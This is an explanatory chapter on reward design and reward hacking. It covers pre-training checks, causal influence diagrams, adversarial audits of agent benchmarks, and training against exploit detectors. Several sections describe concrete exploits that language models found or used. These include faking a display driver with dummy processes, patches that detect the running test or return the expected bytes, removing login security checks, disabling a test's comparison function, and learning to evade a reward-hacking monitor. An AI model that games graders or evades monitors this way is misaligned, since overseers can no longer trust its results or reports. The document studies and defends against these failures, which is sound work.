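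Inoculation also leaves the environment unchanged. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt when the prompt included a sentence pointing towards it, but almost never did so after the experimenters removed that sentence. This is good for users, but during training the models still exploited the loophole instead of doing the task. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their environment, the models' misalignment stayed low without a prompt permitting exploits. But developers can't count on finding every loophole, and Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

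## Checks that can be made before training

A designer can take five steps before training. The first four don't require a trained agent, and the fifth sets up a measurement to check once training starts. These steps won't catch every unintended incentive, as the audit of 147 environments showed.

### Step 1: Use the environment through the agent's interface

For the corridor robot, this means a screen that shows the number 0, two unlabelled buttons and the reward after each press. The tester should not know about the dock or the pit, and should be told only to get the highest total. With the step penalties that made the pit the better choice, the tester would soon find that pressing one button twice gives a higher total than pressing the other 20 times. A tester who saw a drawing of a pit might never try the first button a second time, much as the players in the princess game of Dubey and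 colleagues missed the hidden rewards.

The test is different for an agent that can read, because the labels are part of its observations. The tester should see them too, but shouldn't have the designer's private knowledge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has such a procedure for people who contribute tasks. Its *Quality Assurance* requires a skilled person other than the task's author to attempt the task with the agent's prompt, files and software, and no other information about the solution. If the task takes too long, the tester can instead read the instructions, explore the tools, describe a plan and note anything confusing or missing.

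METR has a tester try the task to check whether it is possible and whether the instructions make sense. A second attempt, in which the tester tries only to raise the score, is worth adding to find exploits.

The tester should also compare what the environment reports with what has changed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a fault in MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with medical records. When the agent writes to a record, it receives a message that the write succeeded, but no record changes. The grader then scores the message. The benchmark's maintainers deliberately left out the write and documented this, but nothing in the agent's prompt or tools mentions it. A tester who wrote to a record and then looked it up would find it unchanged.

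A person can try only a small part of what an agent will try. A tester would probably not have pushed a ramp into a wall at the angle that sent it out of the hide-and-seek field. A program that acts at random can try more behaviors, and running one gives a rough idea of whether an agent learning from scratch will ever find the reward. But random actions rarely complete a long plan, such as surviving in NetHack until a yellow mold appears.

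### Step 2: Rank some behaviours by hand

The designer writes down several complete behaviours, good and bad, adds up the rewards each would earn, and checks that better behaviours get higher totals. This needs only the reward function and some arithmetic. In the corridor, two rollouts would have been enough to show that the pit gave more reward than the dock.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks for reward functions and applies them to published research. The team collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 of them closely, usually writing to the authors for missing details. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning.

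| Check | What to look for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive instead of for the outcome | 13 of 19 papers shaped their rewards, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | A worse drive that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 reward functions preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes the reward accepts in exchange for successful trips | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
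| Loopholes | Bad habits in trained agents that the reward encourages | No catastrophic ones; one car kept to the middle of a racetrack when another line was faster |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that doesn't affect the reward | Not counted |
| Double counting | Two rewards that measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the agent does well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
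| Incomplete description | No mention of the reward, endings, discount factor or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car. Most of the reward functions gave the crashing car more reward, because the crash penalty was too small to cancel what it had earned over half a trip.

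The third check concerns gambles. If a crash is worse than staying parked and a completed trip is better, there is some probability p of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p · G(completed) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a drive. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 6 for a crash. A completed trip is worth 10, a crash halfway is worth 5 − 6 = −1, and staying parked is worth 0. This reward passes the second check, but p is only 1/11. The car breaks even if it crashes on ten trips out of eleven, or once every 6 kilometres. A break-even point of one crash per 100,000 kilometres would require a penalty of 100,000.

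Two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, but both failed this check. Under the most cautious of the nine, a driver would be rated acceptable even with 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by real-world standards.

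Knox and colleagues accept that such a large penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly never to leave its parking space. To avoid this, they suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. In the second approach, the true reward stays fixed and the smaller penalty is a temporary form of shaping.

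Writing out behaviours can also reveal a problem in a reward that looks sensible. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the share of the route it covers. A car that always stops halfway earns 0.5 on average, as does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second car, since the first would always leave them stranded between home and work.

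Their counts cover driving research up to about 2021, so they don't measure how common these faults are today or in other fields. Later work has automated the comparison. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) takes successful and failed rollouts and measures how often the successful ones earn more, without training a new agent for each candidate reward. Successful rollouts tend to be shorter, so a reward for every step can easily rank them below failed ones.

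*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested its measure of agreement, described earlier, with a ranking of 12 rollouts. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the same measure in a racing game, where about 100 comparisons were needed to predict well above chance which trained agents people would prefer. A dozen pairs in the right order are therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound, though a single misordered pair is enough to show that it's faulty.

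The more serious weakness is that the designer has to think of the behaviours. Nobody would have put "ride a box across the field" or "eat a yellow mold" on the list. Returns calculated on paper are also only as accurate as the designer's understanding of the environment. If the software counts something twice, the calculation won't show it. It's safer to replay each behaviour in the actual environment and record the total return.

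### Step 3: Score policies that do no work

Before training, a designer can test how well trivial policies score, such as doing nothing, submitting an empty file, giving the same answer every time or acting at random. If any of these scores well, training may settle on it, because a trivial policy is usually much easier to learn than the task. General Reasoning found 16 environments where a trivial policy scored well.

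τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests under a company's rules, is another example. Its grader checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains certain text. In one task, a customer wants a refund for a ticket that isn't refundable. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never looks at the booking also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that doing nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later counted 5 such tasks among the 115 in the retail test set, or about 4%.

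An unbalanced set of test items has a similar effect. Suppose an agent has to write a program that separates valid files from invalid ones, and the grader tests it on 90 invalid files and 10 valid ones. A program that always answers "invalid" is right 90% of the time. Youden's J, named after the statistician William Youden, corrects for this:

J = true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1

The true-positive rate is the share of valid files that the program accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of invalid files that it rejects. The constant answer has rates of 0 and 1, so J is 0. A program that accepts files at random with probability q has rates of q and 1 − q on average, so its expected J is also 0, whatever q is.

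| Program | Valid files accepted | Invalid files rejected | Accuracy | The two rates multiplied | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "invalid" | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin (on average) | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Does part of the job honestly | 8 of 10 | 63 of 90 | 71% | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Works perfectly | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

If the reward is accuracy, the agent loses 19 points by replacing the constant answer with a real attempt. If the reward is J, it gains half of the maximum. Multiplying the rates also rewards a real attempt more than the constant answer, but guessing still earns a quarter of the maximum, as in the cryptography task described earlier.

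Luck can still raise a program's J. With only 10 valid files, a coin-flipping program's J has a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the best of 16 such programs would typically reach about 0.3. With 90 valid files, the standard deviation would be about 0.07. A high J also doesn't rule out a shortcut that separates the files. If all the valid files are longer than the invalid ones, a program that checks only length gets a J of 1.

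The designer can therefore add policies that ignore what the agent is supposed to attend to. In the cheese maze, a policy that always walks to the top right corner would have earned full reward in every training level. This result would have shown before training that the levels couldn't teach an agent to look for cheese.

Designers can also test a grader by damaging a correct solution and checking that the score falls. METR asks contributors to submit an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one they have, and to confirm that each gets the score they expect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a test of this kind on τ-bench. A replay of a recorded success scored 1, and the score dropped to 0 when the experimenters altered one database entry or gave a wrong answer in the right format. The grader is quite good at catching wrong actions, even though it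 gives some agents credit for doing nothing, so a designer needs to test it with both damaged solutions and an agent that does nothing.

Testing trivial policies will not reveal exploits that take some skill. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task to write a robust program for CoreWars, a game in which two programs fight inside a simulated computer. The grader ran 100 rounds in a row against each opponent and kept the program's memory between rounds. An agent wrote a program that tried two stock strategies in the early rounds, counted the wins and then used the better one. No trivial policy would have scored well on that task, but the score still depended on how the grader scheduled the rounds.

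### Step 4: Draw what the agent can influence

The previous steps test particular behaviours. A causal influence diagram is a drawing of which things affect which, and it lets a designer look for incentives without first thinking of a behaviour that would exploit them. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use three kinds of node:

- a decision node, drawn as a square, is a choice the agent makes
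- a chance node, drawn as a circle, is anything else that can vary, whether or not the agent affects it
- a utility node, drawn as a diamond, is what the agent maximises

An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Arrows into a decision instead show what the agent knows when it decides.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a diagram with one decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. Without such a path, either the agent can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the agent's score.

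Their example is a system that chooses posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers don't want it to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. Leaving out what the system knows about the user, the arrows are:

posts → clicks

posts → later opinions → clicks

original opinions → later opinions

Posts are the decision and clicks are the utility. The user's original opinions affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions, so the system can't have an incentive to control them. The user's later opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks, so the system could have an incentive to control those.

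Whether the incentive exists depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. Suppose the system chooses between two posts:

| | Calm post | Polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate if opinions stayed the same | 30% | 20% |
| Click rate once the post has affected opinions | 30% | 50% |

The best choice is the polarising post. If it had no effect on opinions, its click rate would be 20% instead of 50%, so the system gets more clicks by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive.

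The designers change the reward to remove the system's incentive to influence the user's opinions. A separate model predicts how often the user would click each post given their original opinions, and the designers reward the system for those predicted clicks. Later opinions no longer affect the reward, so the calm post is now the best choice. But if the designers train the model on people who have already seen a series of polarising posts, the posts' effect on opinions will influence the reward again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

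Removing the incentive doesn't prevent side effects. If the original user would have clicked the polarising post 40% of the time, the repaired system would still show it, and the user's opinions would still change, although the system wouldn't gain anything from that change.

The same drawing works for a coding environment. If the agent can edit the test files, the drawing has a path from its actions through those files to the score. Keeping the tests on another computer removes that path, as long as the agent can't reach that computer.

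The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision. Choosing a whole policy in advance can count as one.
- The diagram contains every causal link that matters, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started.
- The agent chooses the best available policy.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. Someone drawing a diagram of the evolved oscillator would have included the transistors and their connections, but probably not the soldering iron on the next bench. A missing arrow can make an incentive look impossible when it isn't. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams are poorly suited to causal links that change over time.

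The third assumption makes the diagram more useful for predicting what very capable agents will do. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent's behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance. Nor does a path from the posts to the user's opinions mean that the system intends to manipulate anyone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from control, from an intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. The paper proves that a path is also necessary for intention, so a designer who removes the path rules out both.

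An agent that makes several decisions in a row may also affect something just to learn from it, as when a robot switches on a light to see where it's going. Everitt and Hutter treat this as harmless if every path from the light to the utility goes through the robot's own later actions. They use the term "tampering incentive" only when some path avoids those actions.

### Step 5: Keep a measure the agent never trains on

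If the first four steps miss a problem, the reward will still rise during training, so the designer needs a second measure that is closer to the real goal and has no influence on training. If the reward rises and this measure doesn't, somebody should watch the recordings.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments. Each has a reward function, which the agent trains on, and a performance function, which the agent never sees. In some of them, the two functions differ by design.

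One test environment is a garden where the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that look watered, while the performance function counts the plants that really are watered. One square of the garden has a bucket. When the agent stands there, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. An agent that spent a whole 100-step episode on that square would receive the maximum reward at each step, but only about 5% of the plants watered at the start would still be watered at the end.

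Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to earn high reward but did badly on the hidden performance function. The same happened in a small version of the boat race, where the agents moved back and forth instead of completing laps. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm could find out about the performance function. They wanted to give other researchers a concrete problem to work on, and they warn that tests like theirs can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

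Two years later, Everitt and Hutter used their diagrams to analyze the problem. They distinguish exploiting a mistake in the reward from changing how the reward is produced, for example by gluing a picture in front of a camera. The bucket is an example of the second because it alters the input to the reward function. For each kind of tampering, they look for a change to the set-up that removes the corresponding path in the diagram.

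Hidden tests have since become common in coding environments, but they differ from a measure kept out of the reward. The agent can't read hidden tests, but its reward depends on them, so training still favours whatever passes. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both. It uses hidden graders to train an agent to design web pages. It also compares a separate signal, which it calls the canary, with the reward from a model that judges the pages, and quarantines the environment if the two diverge.

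A separate measure helps only if it can detect the failure. In StarCraft, the win rate revealed the shield exploit but couldn't have revealed the exploit in which the game's own program won the battle. Where possible, the measure should therefore use different information from the reward, such as the true state of the plants instead of their appearance, or the judgment of a person who watches a sample of episodes.

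Sometimes designers should just train on the better measure. But it may take too much time or too many resources to compute in every episode, or the success it measures, such as winning NetHack, may be too rare for an agent to learn from.

A hidden score, meaning a performance measure kept out of the reward, can still become less reliable if the designer uses it to make choices. A designer who trains 20 agents and keeps the one with the best hidden score is selecting for that score, including any mistakes in it. Editing the reward after each disappointing result has a similar effect, and most of the practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues worked this way. One precaution is to set aside another measure, or a set of unused test levels, and check it only once, after choosing the final agent.

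## Attacking, auditing and repairing environments

A person who tries only to raise the score can check one environment at a time. A capable language model can do the same job on thousands of coding tasks. Developers and researchers now use models this way, in four steps:

1. Attack: give a model the task and ask it to earn the reward without doing the work.
2. Confirm: check that a submission that passed is an exploit and not a correct solution.
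3. Repair: change the grader or the environment so that the exploit fails and correct solutions still pass.
4. Retest: attack the repaired version.

### Attacks on 1,968 terminal tasks

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three models attack 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. The models saw each task but not the grader's code. One task was to set up a virtual display driver on a server so that browser tests could take screenshots at three resolutions. The models found three ways to pass without setting up the driver, and blocking any one of them would have left the other two. They built empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the driver, or replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected ones.

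The models passed the graders in 4,848 rollouts. A judge model classed 3,632 of these as exploits, spread across 323 tasks (16% of all tasks). The researchers checked the first 49 environments with a reported exploit by hand and found no false positives. This suggests that the exploits the judge reported are real, but it doesn't show how many exploits the judge missed.

Published counts of exploitable tasks differ. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 331. A follow-up by much the same team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), counted 409 of 1,860, or 22%. Both papers report 3,632 exploit rollouts, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks. The difference is large for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the count rises from 13 of 89 tasks to 47.

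### Comparing exploits with the reference solution

Rajan confirms exploits by running code instead of asking a judge. The audit, first published in June 2026 and revised that November, covers 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from two software projects. The attacking model sees the problem description, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the answer it must not give. It proposes up to three patches, and the software runs the ones the model is fairly confident about.

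The software first compares the text of each passing patch with the reference solution. If they differ, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the software compares the results with those of the reference solution. A task counts as exploitable if at least one passing patch gives a different result.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 127 patches, and 25 of them, across 14 tasks, passed. The first version of the audit reported that 28.6% of tasks were exploitable. But on three of those 14 tasks, every passing patch was essentially the reference solution, which left 11 exploitable tasks, or 22.4%. One of the real exploits checked whether a particular test was running and changed its behaviour only then. Another returned the literal bytes that the test expected, whatever the input.

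The comparison matters even more when the attacker can't see the reference solution. Without the excerpt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned the reference fix in 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%), compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it had the excerpt. If a bug needs only a one-line fix, fixing it may be the shortest way to pass the tests. The model might also remember some of the fixes from its training data.

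A patch can also differ from the reference solution and still be correct. Rajan therefore gives a stricter count, which includes a task only if the patch and the reference solution produce different results on an input that the problem description mentions.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch (of 49) | Exploitable | Exploitable by the stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
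| Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 32 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference excerpt (average of three runs) | 24 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

### What an attack rate measures

Both attackers had the same tasks, tests and instructions, but the stronger one found exploits in more than twice as many tasks. An attack rate, the share of tasks in which an attacker finds an exploit, therefore depends on the attacker as well as the environment. It also depends on what information the attacker has and how many attempts it gets. Zeng and colleagues found an even wider range on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Before any repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23% of attacks without hints, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 99% when it could read the grader's code.

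The number of attempts matters too. If an attacker finds an exploit with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of finding it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of finding an exploit, three attempts will all miss it 73% of the time, but 16 attempts will all miss it only 19% of the time. An agent may make 16 attempts at a task in a single training step, so it can find exploits that an equally capable attacker missed in an audit.

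Attacking models can miss some faults. Rajan tested 40 graders for scientific tasks on deliberately damaged reference outputs, with changes such as added noise or shuffled rows. Five graders accepted outputs they should have rejected, including one that gave full reward when every location in the answer was "not a number". Single attempts by an attacking model had found no exploit in any of the five.

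An attack rate also doesn't measure how often agents exploit a task when nobody asks them to. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacks found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks. On the other 103 tasks, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%), again using models as reviewers. The two figures cover different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but a task can permit an exploit that models seldom use.

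Comparing pass rates doesn't establish whether models cheated either. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass in any way, so most of the first gap probably arises because those tasks are easier to pass.

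### Repairs that fail

Once an attack has revealed an exploit, a designer can ask a model to write a test that blocks it. The reference solution should pass the new test, and the exploit should fail it. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks, including the three where the supposed exploit was really the reference fix. Of 105 new tests with a clear result, the reference solution failed 65 (61.9%). One test required the `escape()` function to decode HTML characters, although its job is to encode them. Adding such tests would have created more tasks that reject correct work, like those described earlier.

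A model judge then decided whether each test blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of these cases the test failed on the reference solution, and in the other 16 it passed on both the reference solution and the exploit. Discarding tests that failed on the reference solution helped, but in the runs that did this, 16 of the 42 verdicts Rajan could check were still wrong.

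In the run without that filter, the judge marked 7 of the 8 truly exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The figure in the first version of the audit, 9 of 11 tasks repaired, was based on such verdicts. Rajan's own software had also let a later experiment overwrite a file of exploits without raising an error. As a result, in three of the four repair runs, the model wrote tests against 20 exploits, 19 of which were not among the confirmed ones.

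Eight tasks are too few to show how often automated repair fails. Rajan later had more success by running every test and requiring it to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch. For 324 wrong patches in a set of training data, models wrote 290 tests that met both requirements. Each of these tests blocks a known wrong patch, though a new attacker may find another that passes.

People also leave exploits behind. Even after the engineers' clean-up of SWE-Bench Pro, Rajan found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

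### Repairs that block honest work

Zhong and colleagues automated the whole cycle with three models. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver then attempts the task without exploits. If the solver fails, the software undoes the repair. The cycle stops when the hacker fails three times in a row or after a set number of rounds.

An experiment on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, shows why the solver is needed. To save time, the researchers checked repairs against the reference solution instead of a model solver. The success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to zero. But the fixer had also blocked a standard function for loading custom code, which the reference solution didn't use. The final grader rejected every honest solution in the test, although the original had accepted 98% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro.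 The researchers then had a model relax two of the new rules, which restored the 98% acceptance rate while still blocking the known exploits.

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, a model did act as solver. The success rate of a stronger attacker without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a test that compared intermediate calculations with a reference and rejected some legitimate variations.

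In some tasks, no change to the grader's tests would help. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as if the agent had only deleted the file.

Zeng and colleagues moved grading to a separate sandbox that receives only the files the agent is supposed to produce. They also accepted a repair only after a model had reviewed it, known honest solutions had passed again and a solver had succeeded from scratch. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the attacking and repairing. The table gives the share of attacks by stronger models that succeeded before and after:

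| Attacker | No hints | Told about known exploits | Able to read the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% |

The repairs helped much less against attackers that could read the grader's code. Honest success rates stayed within about two percentage points of their original levels. With Opus 5, 91.2% of honest attempts passed after the repairs, but only 71.2% did when the researchers left out the checks on each repair. Omitting the checks also made the graders look more secure, since attacks by Opus 5 with access to the code succeeded 57.5% of the time instead of 63.1%. An attack rate means little without the honest success rate, because a grader that rejected everything would stop every attack.

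Retesting after each repair also exposed further exploits. In one task, the hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests used. The fixer wrote a replacement, and the hacker overwrote that too, so the fixer put the comparison directly into the tests. General Reasoning saw the same displacement during training, but here it happened while the researchers could still repair the environment.

### Wrong fixes in past training data

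Rajan also looked for exploits that had already earned reward. SWE-smith had released 5,016 rollouts used to train a coding model, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches that differed in wording from the reference solution, and 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case the problem description covers.

Many of those differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. In 15 cases, the patch followed the description better than the reference solution did. A model reviewed the evidence and judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. One of these detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table, and another removed security checks from a login service.

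A second model reviewed the same cases. The two models agreed that 6.4% of the patches were wrong, and at least one of them judged 10.5% wrong. The same method gave a rate of 5.4% in another public training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a sample from a third, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

These percentages are rough. Rajan is the sole author, no person labelled the training examples, and one family of models wrote the comparison scripts and all the reviews. The 873 patches came from 12 software projects that Rajan didn't choose at random. The sample excludes patches identical to the reference solution, about 7% of those Rajan could extract, so the share of wrong fixes among all rewarded patches would be slightly lower. The audit doesn't measure whether the wrong fixes made the trained model worse.

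### Screening before training and audits during it

Xiaomi combined attacks before training with audits during it. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, an auditing model reviewed four attempts at each coding task and compared its own assessment of each solution with the reward. This can reveal tests that reject correct work as well as tests that accept wrong work. After cleaning the environments, the developers ran an attacking model that had been given examples of exploits from earlier experiments. It found many exploits that the developers had never seen in training. The developers fixed these and repeated the process until the attacker found no exploit in any environment.

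That result also depends on the attacker. General Reasoning still found leaked solutions in the released MiMo tasks, though these tasks may differ from the ones Xiaomi screened.

During training, the developers regularly searched rollouts for new exploits and used what they found to repair the environments. For many coding tasks, a model also compared all the attempts at each task. If it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, the software set that attempt's reward to zero before calculating advantages.

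Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, and 2 of those copied a leaked fix. Xiaomi's basic formula subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so all four passing attempts start with an advantage of 0.75. The correction sets the reward for the two copies to 0, which lowers the average from 0.25 to 0.125. The two honest attempts then have an advantage of 0.875, and the two copies have −0.125. Training now discourages copying. But if an honest attempt were wrongly flagged as a copy, training would discourage honest work, as it does when a crashed session produces a false zero.

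Xiaomi logged confirmed exploits in less than 2% of rollouts throughout training. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, so 2% would still be about 500 per step. The true share could be higher or lower. If h is the true share of exploits, s is the share of exploits that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest rollouts that it wrongly flags, then the detected share is

d = s·h + f·(1 − h)

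Suppose the detector flags 2% of rollouts (d = 2%). With no false alarms, the true share of exploits is about 2.2% if the detector catches 90% of them, but about 6.7% if it catches only 30%. If it catches 90% and also wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts, the true share is only about 1.1%. Xiaomi's 2% is a limit on d, so calculating the true share h also requires the detection rate s and the false-alarm rate f.

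A designer could estimate s by planting known exploits among the rollouts, but the detector might do worse on unfamiliar ones. Xiaomi's zero-reward rule covers only leaked and outside answers, so it might not cover a patch written to recognise the test's inputs. The detected share can therefore fall because agents exploit the environment less often or because the detector misses more exploits.

### Training against a detector

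Reducing an agent's reward when a detector flags a suspected exploit can teach the agent to use exploits the detector misses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, where they trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems with an exploitable grader.

A detector's accuracy before the model was trained was a poor guide to how well it worked during the model's training. In another environment, where the model wrote biographies and could earn more reward by inventing facts, one detector caught 68% of the exploits in the detector's training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model trained. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy made random mistakes, which have no pattern for the model to learn, and they did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher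 accuracy.

False alarms impose a cost on honest attempts. In the coding environment, the agent gets 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests, and it loses 3 if the detector flags its work. Suppose the detector is right 90% of the time and the agent can solve 35% of problems honestly. The expected rewards are:

exploit: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

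False alarms lower the average reward for an honest attempt by 0.3, but honesty still earns more than the exploit. If the agent could solve only 10% of the problems, an honest attempt would earn 0.5 on average, and the exploit would earn more despite the detector. Wong and colleagues' results fit this. With no detector, every training run on the hard problems ended in exploitation, compared with 60% of runs on the easier ones.

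Wong and colleagues recommend setting a detector to catch more exploits even if it raises more false alarms. They report that no method they tried fully removed the exploits without reducing performance, though they tested only one small model.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a better trade-off. They trained a detector against a model that was looking for exploits, then used the detector to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 18.4% of coding answers gamed the tests, compared with 56.9% under ordinary training, and the pass rate on hidden tests was slightly higher (38.4% against 37.1%). The rewards came from a model trained on human preferences, not from a task environment, so the method may not work as well on a grader that runs code.

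## Whether better design or better agents can close the gap

In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, repairs stopped most attacks by stronger models, but far fewer when the attackers could read the grader's code. One reading is that unintended incentives are engineering faults that careful design will remove. Another is Goodhart's law, the idea that any measurable stand-in for a goal fails once an agent optimises it hard enough.

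Krakovna and colleagues add that nobody wants to remove the inventiveness behind exploits. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that surprised human experts, and a robot arm that flips a Lego block has also found an unexpected way to score. They put both on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell inventive solutions from exploits. They also expect specification to matter more as learning algorithms improve, because a good algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a poor one would miss.

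### When a proxy can't be hacked

As defined at the start, a proxy is hackable if some policy earns more than another under the proxy but less under the true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when a proxy is not hackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the designer rewards only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom, none of the eight possible choices of rooms earns more than another choice that the owner would prefer.

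The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally in environments with finitely many states and actions. If policies can be random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same return.

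A simplified version of the proof uses three policies. If the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. We can rescale the returns so that the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns 0. Suppose a third policy earns 7 under the proxy but 5 under the true reward. An agent that follows the best policy 60% of the time and the worst policy otherwise earns 6 under both, so it does better than the third policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy. Every such mixture is ruled out only if each policy earns the same rescaled return under both rewards. This version assumes the agent picks a policy at random and sticks to it, but the theorem also covers agents that randomise at each step.

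Considering only good policies doesn't help, since the theorem still holds for the set of all policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best. If the set of policies is finite, some imperfect proxy never reverses the true ranking of any two of them. But the designer still has to find that proxy, and most learning agents can vary the probabilities of their actions continuously, so their set of policies isn't finite.

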